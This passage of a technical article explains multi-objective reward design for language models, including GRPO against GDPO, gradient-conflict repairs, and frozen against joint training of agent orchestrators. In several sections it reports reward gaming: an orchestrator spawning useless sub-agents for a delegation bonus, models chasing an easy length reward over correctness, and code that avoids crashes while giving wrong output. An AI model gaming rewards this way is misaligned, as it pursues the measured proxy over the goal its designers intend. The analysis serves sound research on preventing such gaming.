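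This approach can require many policies. If the designer varies the weights in steps of a tenth, there are 11 combinations for two objectives and 1,001 for five. A set trained with weighted sums would still lack the policy that scores (4, 4). Someone must also choose which policy to use. In a hierarchy, the manager could choose, but it would need a reward that reflected the right trade-off, so the designer would face the original problem again one level up.

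A second alternative is a non-linear utility, such as the lowest score on any objective. This gives the three policies 0, 0 and 4, so it selects the compromise. However, the utilities of separate periods don't add up to the utility of the whole. A shift whose first half scores (4, 0) and whose second half scores (0, 4) has a lowest total of 4, but the lowest scores of the two halves add up to 0. The best action therefore depends on what the robot has already achieved. If it has been punctual but careless all morning, for example, it should spend the afternoon being careful. The learner has to track its running totals, and methods that pass a value back one step at a time only work if the state includes those totals.

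This difficulty disappears when the system receives its score only once, for a finished product. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained a language model to redesign drug molecules. Each task requires the model to improve some properties, such as toxicity, and leave others roughly as they are. They compared a plain average of the property scores with a geometric mean, which is close to zero if any one score is close to zero. They also tried GDPO, which rescales each reward separately, and combined its rescaled scores using either the average or a smooth version of the minimum. A last step put the raw scores on a common scale between 0 and 1. These are the results for a model with seven billion parameters:

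| Training | Success rate | Similarity to the original molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, average | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean, common scale | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, average | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum, common scale | 47.0% | 0.59 |

Training on the average made the model worse than no training at all. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model pursuing the properties that were easy to improve and sacrificing the rest. Mismatched scales can't fully explain the result, because GDPO removes most of that mismatch and still scored lowest. The size of the gains is less certain because the same software estimated the properties during training and in the final test, so the model may have partly learned what that software overrates.

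The third alternative is a strict priority, or lexicographic order. The designer ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent such an order in general. A strict order is also often too strict. If avoiding collisions comes first, the best policy is to keep the robot on its charger, and punctuality never counts because no policy that moves the robot is exactly as safe. Designers can soften the rule with a threshold, but they have to know which thresholds are achievable. For example, requiring at least 3 for punctuality and then maximising safety selects the policy that scores (4, 4).

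A carefully chosen weight can imitate a priority over part of the range of answer scores. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a model that answers questions by searching for documents receives up to 1 for its answer and up to 0.25 for finding useful documents. A completely wrong answer can therefore never outrank a completely right one, but the bonus can still reverse the order of partly right answers. An answer that scores 0.5 with perfect searching totals 0.75 and beats one that scores 0.7 with useless searching. Before training, the researchers tested several weights on 3,840 saved attempts, counting how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers or turned a positive advantage into a negative one. This check takes little compute, and designers of other reward sums could use it.

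### When two rewards push the policy in opposite directions

Rewards can also interfere during training, even if the designer is satisfied with the weights. A neural network learns by following the gradient of an objective, which gives the rate at which the objective rises as each parameter increases. The gradients of two objectives conflict if their inner product is negative, which means that a small step along one gradient lowers the other objective.

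Suppose a policy has only two adjustable numbers, and the gradients for punctuality and safety are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (-2, 1)$. The gradients conflict because their inner product, $1 \times (-2) + 0 \times 1 = -2$, is negative. An ordinary update follows their sum, $(-1, 1)$. To a first approximation, a step of $(-1, 1)$ changes each objective by the inner product of its gradient with the step, so punctuality falls by 1 and safety rises by 3.

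A common repair is PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. When two gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}\,b = (0.2,\ 0.4), \qquad b' = b - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a = (0,\ 1)$$

The new update is $a' + b' = (0.2, 1.4)$. Punctuality now rises by 0.2 and safety by 1, so both improve.

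The two steps are equally long, but the original one raises the total of the two objectives by 2 and the repaired one by only 1.2. If the shared objective is that total, the repair slows progress towards it. Projection makes more sense when the designer wants no objective to get worse, or when a network can do well on both objectives but their gradients conflict during training.

Projection also can't resolve a trade-off between objectives. If the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, it removes both and learning stops. Gradients typically oppose each other like this on the Pareto front, where any small gain in one objective makes the other worse. Projection therefore tends to stop wherever training first reaches the front, which depends on the starting point and the order of the data as well as on what the designer wants. With three or more objectives, removing one conflict can also create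 another.

*ACE-SQL* (2026) trains a single language model both to select the database columns relevant to a question and to write the query. Each role has its own training signal, but both update the same network. To stabilise training, *ACE-SQL* uses PCGrad, which projects out the conflicting part of each gradient. Without this projection, a high share of the gradient pairs conflicted throughout training, which the paper gives as the reason that simply adding the gradients can make the model worse at both roles.

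Gradients conflict more in some parts of a network than in others. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compares gradients from chat and mathematics and finds that the amount of conflict differs greatly between modules, the blocks that make up the model. Projecting the whole gradient at once can be too cautious, so its method projects within each module. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) maps, layer by layer, where the gradients from mathematics, question answering, code and writing conflict and where they reinforce each other.

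Working in smaller pieces can also save memory. PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every objective, and a single gradient for a seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) calls this impractical for large models and instead resolves conflicts in one small block of the gradient at a time, so the extra memory doesn't grow with the number of objectives.

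Reinforcement learning may suffer less from such conflicts than training on example answers does. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the advantage. Every answer's gradient contains a component common to the whole group. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so that component cancels and only the differences between answers can interfere with other tasks. This result is about separate tasks, but two rewards applied to the same group of answers can still rank them differently.

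### How a summed reward loses information

GRPO has a further problem with several rewards, which NVIDIA's researchers analysed in *GDPO*. GRPO adds up the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for each answer before it normalises within the group, so the advantage of answer $j$ is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad R_j = r_{1,j} + \dots + r_{n,j}.$$

In a group of two answers scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, and the advantages stay the same. An answer that meets both requirements therefore gives the model no stronger a signal than one that meets only one. Of the six possible pairs of totals, the three with equal totals give advantages of zero, and the other three all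 give −0.7071 and 0.7071.

GDPO normalises each reward separately, so totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.4142 and 1.4142, because the better answer scores higher on both rewards. A second normalisation, across the whole batch of questions, stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards, and training occasionally failed without it.

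GDPO restores less information than the researchers suggest. In their example, three answers each total 1, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they state that GDPO would not. But with equal weights, the normalised scores are about 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so each answer's scores still sum to zero. *GD²PO* (2026) argues more broadly that GDPO remains highly vulnerable to conflicts between rewards because it still ends with one number per answer.

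Normalising a sum can also amplify noise. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, explain that if one reward tends to rise when another falls, the totals barely vary and GRPO divides by a number close to zero. Two answers that total 1.00 and 1.01 then get the same advantages as two that total 0 and 2. In their tests on questions about images, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy by 2% on average.

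### Tests on tool use, mathematics and code

NVIDIA first trained two small models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and one for the required format. Over five runs, the model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy and followed the format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. The model with three billion parameters averaged 40.9% and 82.2% with GDPO, and 39.2% and 81.6% with GRPO. The team also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would keep a total reward of 1 distinct from a total of 2, but the model then never learned the format.

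In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. These rewards compete because hard problems often need long reasoning. GDPO and GRPO both reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 training steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness recovered better with GDPO, and with GRPO the smallest model's correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps.

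Across three models and five benchmarks, fewer answers exceeded the length limit with GDPO in all fifteen comparisons. GDPO was also more accurate on every benchmark with the smallest model, but with the two larger models it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one. On AIME, a set of competition problems and the hardest of the five benchmarks, it led by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points. However, shortening the answers with either method left every model less accurate on AIME than it had been before training.

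The coding experiments used up to three rewards: the share of test cases passed, a reward for short and fully correct programs, and a reward for programs that ran without crashing. With the first two rewards, GDPO's test-case pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, and the two methods had a similar share of answers over the length limit. With all three, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer crashes.

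Adding a reward for not crashing to the reward for passing tests lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks, even though avoiding crashes would seem to help a program pass. On the benchmark with the largest drop, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%, while the crash rate fell from 36.2% to 28.0%. One possible reason is that a program can earn the extra reward by running without crashing, even if its output is wrong.

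### An easy reward that wins at almost any weight

When a model favours brevity over correctness, lowering the weight on the length reward may have little effect unless the reduction is large. NVIDIA tested this on a seven-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upward. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. NVIDIA's explanation is that the length reward is much easier to earn, so the model maximises it first unless the weights differ enough to offset the gap in difficulty.

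With GRPO, there is also an arithmetical reason why weights can fail. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* notes that a bonus still provides a learning signal when all the answers in a group have the same outcome score, for example because they are all wrong. The bonus is then the only thing that varies. If answer $j$ earns a bonus of $p_j$ with weight $\alpha$, its advantage is

$$\frac{\alpha p_j - \alpha \operatorname{mean}(p)}{\alpha \operatorname{std}(p)} = \frac{p_j - \operatorname{mean}(p)}{\operatorname{std}(p)}.$$

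The weight cancels on a problem that the model never solves, so a tiny bonus for brevity has as much influence there as a large one. Because GDPO applies its weights after normalising each reward, this cancellation can't explain why GDPO also responded so little.

NVIDIA's more effective remedy, which earlier work had also used, was to pay the easy reward only after the model has met the harder requirement:

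$$\tilde r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and within the limit,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

These are the results on AIME for the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, any short answer earns the length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, any short answer earns the length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
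| GRPO, only correct short answers earn it | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, only correct short answers earn it | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO and the conditioned reward, the model became more accurate than before training and still kept most of its answers short. The weights also began to work as intended, in that lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

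Conditioning the easier reward on the harder one builds a priority into the total. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one earns 1, and a correct and short one earns 2, so brevity can never make up for a mistake. Separate normalisation can give a well-formatted wrong answer a higher advantage than a correct one. Conditioning prevents this because any answer that earns the easier reward has also earned the harder one. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from the easier reward until it meets the harder requirement at least occasionally.

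Another group's results suggest that the conditioning may matter more than the separate normalisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which collects lessons from reinforcement learning runs on language models, reports four attempts with variants of GDPO. One with five rewards failed because each reward diluted the others. Another was unstable, a third ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and a fourth had learned nothing after about 250. None of them beat a single summed reward that added its extra rewards only for correct answers. Some of these failures came from implementation faults, so they are weak evidence about GDPO itself, but the group's conclusion about extra rewards agrees with NVIDIA's own results.

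It can be hard to predict which reward will be easy to learn. When *SAW* (2026) trained a model to use tools with GRPO and equal weights, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. *SAW* therefore adjusts the weights during training.

Equal treatment can also be wrong when one of the aims is safety. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains language models to act as caregivers, objects that GDPO would make safety just one of five normalised rewards. Enough success on the other four could then outweigh a safety failure. A designer could prevent this by giving the other four rewards only for safe answers, but a model that rarely produced safe answers at first would then have little to learn from except the safety reward.

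## Training all levels at once or holding some fixed

Most guarantees about assigned rewards, including those for HAAR and HiMPo, assume that one level learns while the others stay fixed. Many systems train every level together anyway. Results from robotics are mixed. Freezing a trained worker beat HIRO's joint training at apple gathering, but HAAR did better than a method with frozen skills.

Much of the recent work on this question uses language-model agents. In a common design, one model, the orchestrator, splits a task among other models, called executors or sub-agents. The orchestrator is the manager, its written instructions are the sub-goals, and the executors are the workers.

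### A good sub-goal dropped too early

Suppose a delivery robot's manager can send it over a ramp or along a corridor. After practising both routes, the worker would deliver 90% of parcels sent over the ramp and 60% of those sent along the corridor. At the start of training, it delivers only 10% over the ramp and 40% along the corridor. The manager tries both, finds the corridor works better, and stops choosing the ramp. The worker then practises only the corridor and reaches 60% there. Its success rate on the ramp stays at 10%, so the manager keeps choosing the corridor.

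This problem is called non-stationarity. The worker is part of the manager's environment, because the probability $P_\mu(s' \mid s, g)$ of ending in state $s'$ after the order $g$ depends on the worker's policy $\mu$. Whenever training changes $\mu$, the manager's task changes slightly. HIRO rewrites old orders to update the records in memory, but this can't give the worker the practice on the ramp that it never had.

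Freezing the worker stops it from changing while the manager learns, but the result depends on when the designer freezes it. If the designer freezes the worker before any training, the manager correctly picks the corridor and delivers 40%. If the worker practises both routes before being frozen, the manager learns to pick the ramp and delivers 90%. Training both levels together gave 60%, but it could also have reached 90% if the worker had mastered the ramp before the manager stopped choosing it.

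### The case for freezing the executors

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how developers train teams of language models and finds that freezing the executors is the most common arrangement and requires the fewest resources. For example, Puppeteer (Dang et al., 2025) trains an orchestrator with a central critic and leaves the sub-agents unchanged.

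A frozen executor is part of the orchestrator's environment. If the orchestrator's reward is the outcome of the task, the only learner is trained on the shared objective, so the same-direction test holds automatically. Nobody has to work out how much of a failure the executor caused, because the executor won't change.

Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) trains an orchestrator while holding its sub-agents fixed. The model can direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 coordinated steps, according to Kimi's announcement. During training, the sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their outputs as observations. Moonshot says it doesn't train the sub-agents as well because credit would be ambiguous and training unstable. Credit is ambiguous because the final answer can be correct even if some sub-agents did their work badly, or wrong even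 if some did it well. Moonshot doesn't support these reasons with a measured comparison to joint training.

Freezing the sub-agents doesn't make the orchestrator's problem completely stable. Moonshot still describes the feedback from sub-agents as non-stationary. To save computation, it also trains the orchestrator with small sub-agents first and switches to larger ones later, which deliberately changes the environment once.

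### How E3-Orch trains an orchestrator

*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also trains only the orchestrator. In each round, the orchestrator proposes a milestone, an intermediate result that someone could check, and writes a plan for reaching it. The plan lists the subtasks, the executor assigned to each, and which subtasks need the output of others. The program runs independent subtasks in parallel and returns the results to the orchestrator, which then proposes another milestone or gives its final answer.

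The executors are fixed, but the orchestrator still makes many decisions before the answer is checked. To separate the effects of these decisions, the program returns to one of them, keeps everything before it, has the orchestrator choose again, and reruns everything after it. It can replace a milestone and its plan, or only the plan.

Each decision then has several runs that followed from it. If $k$ of $n$ runs succeeded, the reward for performance is

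$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision has a higher success rate than one that failed in all $n$ runs. A decision with one success in one run gets 0.83, and one with four in four gets 0.996, although both have a perfect record. The aim is to give more credit where there is more evidence.

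The formula gives two successes in four runs a score of 0.92, higher than one success in one run, even though the single success suggests a higher success rate. The reward measures how certain it is that a decision does better than failure, which isn't quite the shared objective. Still, using the plain average of the runs instead lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points across three groups of benchmarks. Replacing the branching runs with independent ones lowered them by 3.5 to 4.2 points.

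Two further rewards favour efficient execution and well-formed plans. Liu and colleagues normalise the three rewards separately, as in GDPO. Summing the rewards before normalising them lowered performance by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

### Gains limited by the executors' skill

The drawback of freezing is that the orchestrator can only make better use of skills that the executors already have. Liu and colleagues' results give a sense of how much this matters. They trained the orchestrator with executors based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and then tested it both with those and with the stronger GPT-5-mini. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, WebShop is a simulated shopping site, and GAIA has questions that require research and tools. ReAct is a standard prompt that has a single model alternate between reasoning and acting. The figures are success rates in per cent:

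| System | Executor | ALFWorld | WebShop | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no orchestrator | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 19.5 | 3.1 |
| Puppeteer | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.2 | 54.1 | 14.3 |
| E3-Orch | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 | 62.7 | 20.5 |
| ReAct, no orchestrator | GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 77.2 | 29.1 |
| Puppeteer | GPT-5-mini | 92.5 | 85.1 | 40.1 |
| E3-Orch | GPT-5-mini | 95.1 | 89.4 | 45.7 |

On all three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini working alone beat the best team of smaller models. Changing the executors raised E3-Orch's ALFWorld score by 24.9 points, whereas with the smaller executors it led the next-best orchestrator by only 1.4 points. Still, orchestration more than doubled the small model's score from working alone, so an orchestrator can help a lot even when the executor is weak.

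The table also shows a practical advantage of freezing. The orchestrator used GPT-5-mini executors well without retraining, although it had never worked with them in training. It also learned when to choose a stronger, more expensive executor over a cheaper one. During training, the cheaper executor's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld.

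Frozen executors can give the orchestrator feedback during a task as well as a final result. In Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, a sub-agent can pause and ask the orchestrator for a clearer task, another tool or a larger budget. Training uses these requests to find problems in the original delegation. A request to clarify a vague sub-goal counts as evidence against the instruction, but a request that arises because the user has changed the task doesn't. The orchestrator then learns to imitate the choices it would make if it had known about the request, and it also learns from the final outcome. With small orchestrators, the combination raised success by 10.0% on average over other training methods. However, the executor doesn't learn to need less help, because it stays frozen.

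An orchestrator can also be improved separately without reinforcement learning. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned theirs on expert examples and report a gain of 11.51% on GAIA.

### Training planning and execution together

In a second survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), Zhang credits ArCHer, from early 2024, with pioneering hierarchical reinforcement learning for multi-turn language-model agents. HiPER, by Peng and colleagues, adds a level for sub-goals that last several turns, above ArCHer's message and token levels.

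A single language model chooses both the sub-goals and the actions. At each turn it writes whether to keep or switch the current sub-goal, then the sub-goal itself, then an action. If it keeps the sub-goal, it copies the old text. In the task of cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet, it might keep the sub-goal "find a cup" for three turns and then switch to "clean the cup". The switches divide the run into segments with one sub-goal each.

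HiPER computes a separate advantage for each of the three decisions, using two value estimates. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the expected return when the model is about to choose a new sub-goal in state $s$, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the expected return once it has committed to sub-goal $o$.

For a segment that starts in state $s$, lasts $m$ turns, collects a discounted reward of $\tilde r$ and ends in state $s'$, the basic planning signal is

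$$\delta^{\text{high}} = \tilde r + \gamma^{m} V^{\text{high}}(s') - V^{\text{high}}(s).$$

The full planning advantage also adds later segments' signals, with decreasing weight. The execution advantage works turn by turn inside the segment. If it uses all the rewards up to the segment's end, its value for the first action is

$$A^{\text{low}} = \tilde r + \gamma^{m} V^{\text{high}}(s') - V^{\text{low}}(s,o).$$

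The two formulas differ only in what they subtract. Suppose there is no discounting and the expected return is 0.5 before the model chooses a sub-goal. Choosing "find a cup" raises it to 0.6, and finding the cup raises it to 0.7. The sub-goal gets a signal of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The first action gets only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, because choosing a good sub-goal had already raised the expected return to 0.6. Likewise, the executor isn't penalised when the planner chooses a poor sub-goal, because the value subtracted from the executor's signal is already low.

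The third advantage is for keeping or switching. Let $q$ be 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept its sub-goal, and let $\beta$ be the probability it gave to switching. Then

$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q - \beta)\,\big[V^{\text{high}}(s) - V^{\text{low}}(s, o_{\text{old}})\big].$$

If a new sub-goal would be worth 0.7, the old one is worth 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.2, then switching gets $0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.24$ and keeping the old sub-goal gets $-0.2 \times 0.3 = -0.06$. The model therefore learns to abandon a sub-goal when continuing it is worth less than choosing again.

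### When several levels can move at once

Peng and colleagues prove that these advantages add up to the right direction for the whole policy. Leaving discounting aside, the gradient of the shared objective is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \big[\nabla \log \pi(q_t)\,A^{\text{switch}}_t + q_t \nabla \log \pi(o_t)\,A^{\text{high}}_t + \nabla \log \pi(a_t)\,A^{\text{low}}_t\big],$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of each decision in its context. This theorem doesn't require any level to stand still. All three advantages measure the same return under the same current policy, so a small enough step along the exact gradient raises $J$ even though every level changes.

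The reason is easiest to see with separate parameters for a manager, $\theta$, and a worker, $\phi$. If they change by $\Delta\theta$ and $\Delta\phi$, the change in $J$ is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta J \cdot \Delta\theta + \nabla_\phi J \cdot \Delta\phi + \Delta\theta^{\top}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\,\Delta\phi,$$

plus terms for the curvature within each level. The first two terms are what each level would gain by moving alone. The interaction is a product of two small changes, so halving both steps halves the gains but cuts the interaction to a quarter. Non-stationarity is thus most harmful when the levels take large steps, or when they learn from old experience or outdated value estimates.

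Following the correct gradient at every step can still lead to a poor solution, though. In the ramp example, the manager's gradient favours the corridor from the start because the worker currently does worse on the ramp. HiPER's planning advantage would have the same effect, since it uses what the executor actually achieved. Joint training finds the ramp only if the worker improves on it before the manager's preference for the corridor grows too strong. Updating the manager more slowly or exploring more would give the worker longer to improve.

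Training several agents together can also be unstable. Zhang's survey of agent teams cites Dr. MAS, which found this problem with ordinary GRPO and stabilised training by normalising each agent's advantages separately. M-GRPO gives its upper and lower layers separate advantages. DEPART alternates between training the planner and the executor, so each is held fixed only while the other trains.

### HiPER's results

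Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld and WebShop with two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaging over three runs. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, which has no explicit hierarchy but compares both whole trajectories and individual steps taken from the same state. With the seven-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for GiGPO. HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while PPO and GRPO needed about 140.

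The gains were largest where one subtask depends on another. With the smaller model, success at finding two objects and putting both in place rose from 76.4% with GiGPO to 91.3% with HiPER. On WebShop, HiPER's four-point lead with the smaller model is less certain because its results had a standard deviation of nine points.

HiPER also changes the prompt, which might help by itself. Peng and colleagues therefore trained the baselines with the same format of switches, sub-goals and actions. These are the success rates on ALFWorld for the model with 1.5 billion parameters:

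| Training | ReAct prompt | Prompt with sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

PPO is the closest comparison, because HiPER uses the same kind of update. HiPER leads ordinary PPO by 27.1 points. The prompt accounts for 13.1 of them, and the other 14.0 came with the separate advantages. HiPER leads GiGPO with the same prompt by only 4.2 points, and the spreads of their three runs overlap.

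Early in training, the model switched sub-goals often, and later it held them for longer. It didn't end up either switching at every turn or never switching, although its only reward was the task's outcome.

These experiments compare a hierarchy with flat learners, so they don't show whether training the executor helped. Comparing HiPER's 97.4% in ALFWorld with E3-Orch's 70.2% doesn't show this either, even though both used Qwen2.5-7B to act and only HiPER trained it to do so. E3-Orch learned from about 7,000 problems of many kinds, while HiPER trained on ALFWorld's household tasks. The tests also differ. Before any training, the same model with a ReAct prompt scored 14.1% in Peng and colleagues' set-up and 31.2% in Liu and colleagues'.

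### Bonuses for delegating

An orchestrator can stop delegating for the same reason that the manager dropped the ramp. According to *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), if reinforcement learning starts from a model that can't yet write valid calls to agents and tools, most attempts at delegation end in an error, so the model learns to answer directly instead. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model first on examples, including some of recovering from failed calls.

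Moonshot calls its version of this problem serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Moonshot responded by rewarding delegation, which led the orchestrator to start large numbers of sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism.

A simple example reproduces this incentive. Suppose the orchestrator earns 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.02 for each sub-agent. With five useful sub-agents, it answers 60% of questions correctly, and its expected reward is $0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7$. With fifty useless ones, it answers only 40% correctly, but its expected reward is $0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4$. The scheme fails both tests of agreement, as do the points for arriving at the charger.

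Moonshot's repair was a second bonus, for the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete. The full reward is

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}},$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the task's outcome. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero over the course of training. The second bonus makes impossible or meaningless subtasks less attractive, but an orchestrator could still collect it by handing out trivial ones. Reducing the weights to zero is therefore the more important part of the repair, since the final policy then has nothing to gain from delegation that doesn't help. Zhang's survey of agent teams warns that serial collapse can return as the bonuses fade, and notes that Moonshot hasn't disclosed the schedule.

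Moonshot also limits the length of a run in a way that favours useful delegation. When sub-agents work in parallel, only the slowest one counts:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big(S^{\text{main}}_t + \max_i S^{\text{sub}}_{t,i}\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the number of steps that the orchestrator or sub-agent $i$ takes in stage $t$. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 20 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 21 steps. Dividing the sub-agents' work evenly would reduce the count to 15. Adding ten sub-agents with trivial tasks wouldn't change the count, so the limit neither encourages nor penalizes useless workers.

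In Moonshot's training curves, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. This is consistent with the repair having worked, but it doesn't separate the effects of the second bonus, the fading weights and the limit on steps.

Other intermediate rewards can encourage similar behaviour. Zhang reports that models rewarded for successful tool calls make redundant ones, and that some methods prevent this by rewarding calls only when the task succeeds. E3-Orch's reward for well-formed plans is harder to exploit than a bonus for each extra sub-agent, because each plan can earn it only once. When every plan in a group is well formed, the reward's normalised advantage is zero, so it no longer affects training.

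### Which decisions receive credit

Zhang's survey of agent teams covers 84 works up to May 4, 2026, and sorts them by the finest unit that receives a separate learning signal. The most common unit is the individual agent (23 works), followed by roles such as planner or critic (10), the orchestrator (8), single turns (5) and messages between agents (2). The other 36 are mostly benchmarks and background works, to which this classification doesn't apply. Methods usually start with credit for the whole team and generally inherit a standard way of passing credit to tokens.

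Zhang's second survey, which runs to July 31, 2026, found 56 methods whose main purpose is to assign credit. Of these, 21 deal with reasoning in a single answer, 31 with agents that act over many turns or with a mixture of the two, and only four with several agents. The counts describe selected papers rather than the whole field, but the pattern is plausible.

Among the eight works on orchestrators, Zhang found none that explicitly trains the decision to stop and answer, and none that gives credit for a decision not to delegate. HiPER's advantage for switching comes close to training the decision to stop, but it applies to ending a sub-goal, not the task.

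Credit for not delegating is difficult because a finished run doesn't show what another choice would have led to. In the second survey, Zhang defines the credit for an action $a$ by comparing it with an alternative $a'$ from the same restored state:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state},\ \rho\big]$$

$R$ is the outcome, and $\rho$ is everything that determines what happens afterwards, including the later policy. Restoring the conversation's text isn't enough if a website or file has changed since. E3-Orch's branches and COLLATOR's edited plans are attempts at this kind of comparison.

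The term $\rho$ also shows why credit and non-stationarity are hard to separate. When the worker is untrained, the credit for ordering the ramp instead of the corridor is $0.1 - 0.4 = -0.3$. Once the worker has practised both, the credit is $0.9 - 0.6 = +0.3$. Both values are correct, but even a perfect measurement of the first would lead the manager away from the ramp, which is the better route after practice.

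Zhang also worries that methods combining several units could count the same contribution twice, for example by rewarding both a useful message and the delegation that produced it. HiPER's theorem suggests that the planner and the executor can both receive credit for the same outcome, such as finding the cup, as long as each advantage measures the effect of that level's own decision. Double counting is an error when two signals reward the same decision for the same effect.

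### Frozen against joint on equal terms

A fair test would use the same task, starting model, prompt and total computation for every setup. The planner and executor would be separate copies of the model, so that either could be frozen. The first setup would train only the planner. The second would train the executor on a wide range of sub-goals, freeze it, and then train the planner. The third would train both together with HiPER's advantages, and the fourth would alternate between training the planner and training the executor. In every setup, the planner's reward would be only the task's outcome, because a bonus for delegating in one setup would make the comparison unfair.

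The computation would have to include the executor's practice in the second group and the text that executors generate in every group. Frozen executors need no updates, but they still have to run, and the planner-only group could use the computation saved for more attempts. Each arrangement would also need more than three runs because results vary so much between runs on these benchmarks.

If joint training beat the first group but only equalled the second, its advantage would come from a more skilled executor, and designers could get the same benefit by training the levels in order. If it beat both, the levels would be learning something from each other that separate training misses. Swapping planners and executors between the groups after training would help to show whether a jointly trained executor had gained general skill, which would let it do well with any planner, or had adapted to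 its own planner's instructions and did well only with that planner.

The experiment should also vary the executor's initial skill. Based on the ramp example, joint training should help most when the executor is weak but learns quickly, and freezing the executor should work better when it is already competent and training it further would mainly disturb the planner.

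## Whether the gains come from reward assignment or from exploration

Hierarchical systems often outperform flat ones, but their reward scheme may not be the cause. A manager that sets a sub-goal every ten steps affects both what the system experiences and how it learns from that experience. Klissarov and colleagues list credit assignment and exploration as separate benefits of hierarchy, but most experiments introduce both at once.

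According to the credit explanation, a hierarchy helps because credit for a reward has to pass back through fewer decisions. If a reward lies 1,000 steps from the start, a learner that passes value back one step at a time needs about 1,000 updates before the first action gets any credit, while a manager whose sub-goals each last ten steps needs about 100.

According to the exploration explanation, a hierarchy helps because the agent keeps moving in the same direction for several steps. A robot that moves one metre in a random direction at every step is typically about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ metres from its starting point after 1,000 steps. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it makes 100 random moves of ten metres and typically ends up $10\sqrt{100} = 100$ metres away. This makes it more likely to find a distant reward, however the system later divides the credit.

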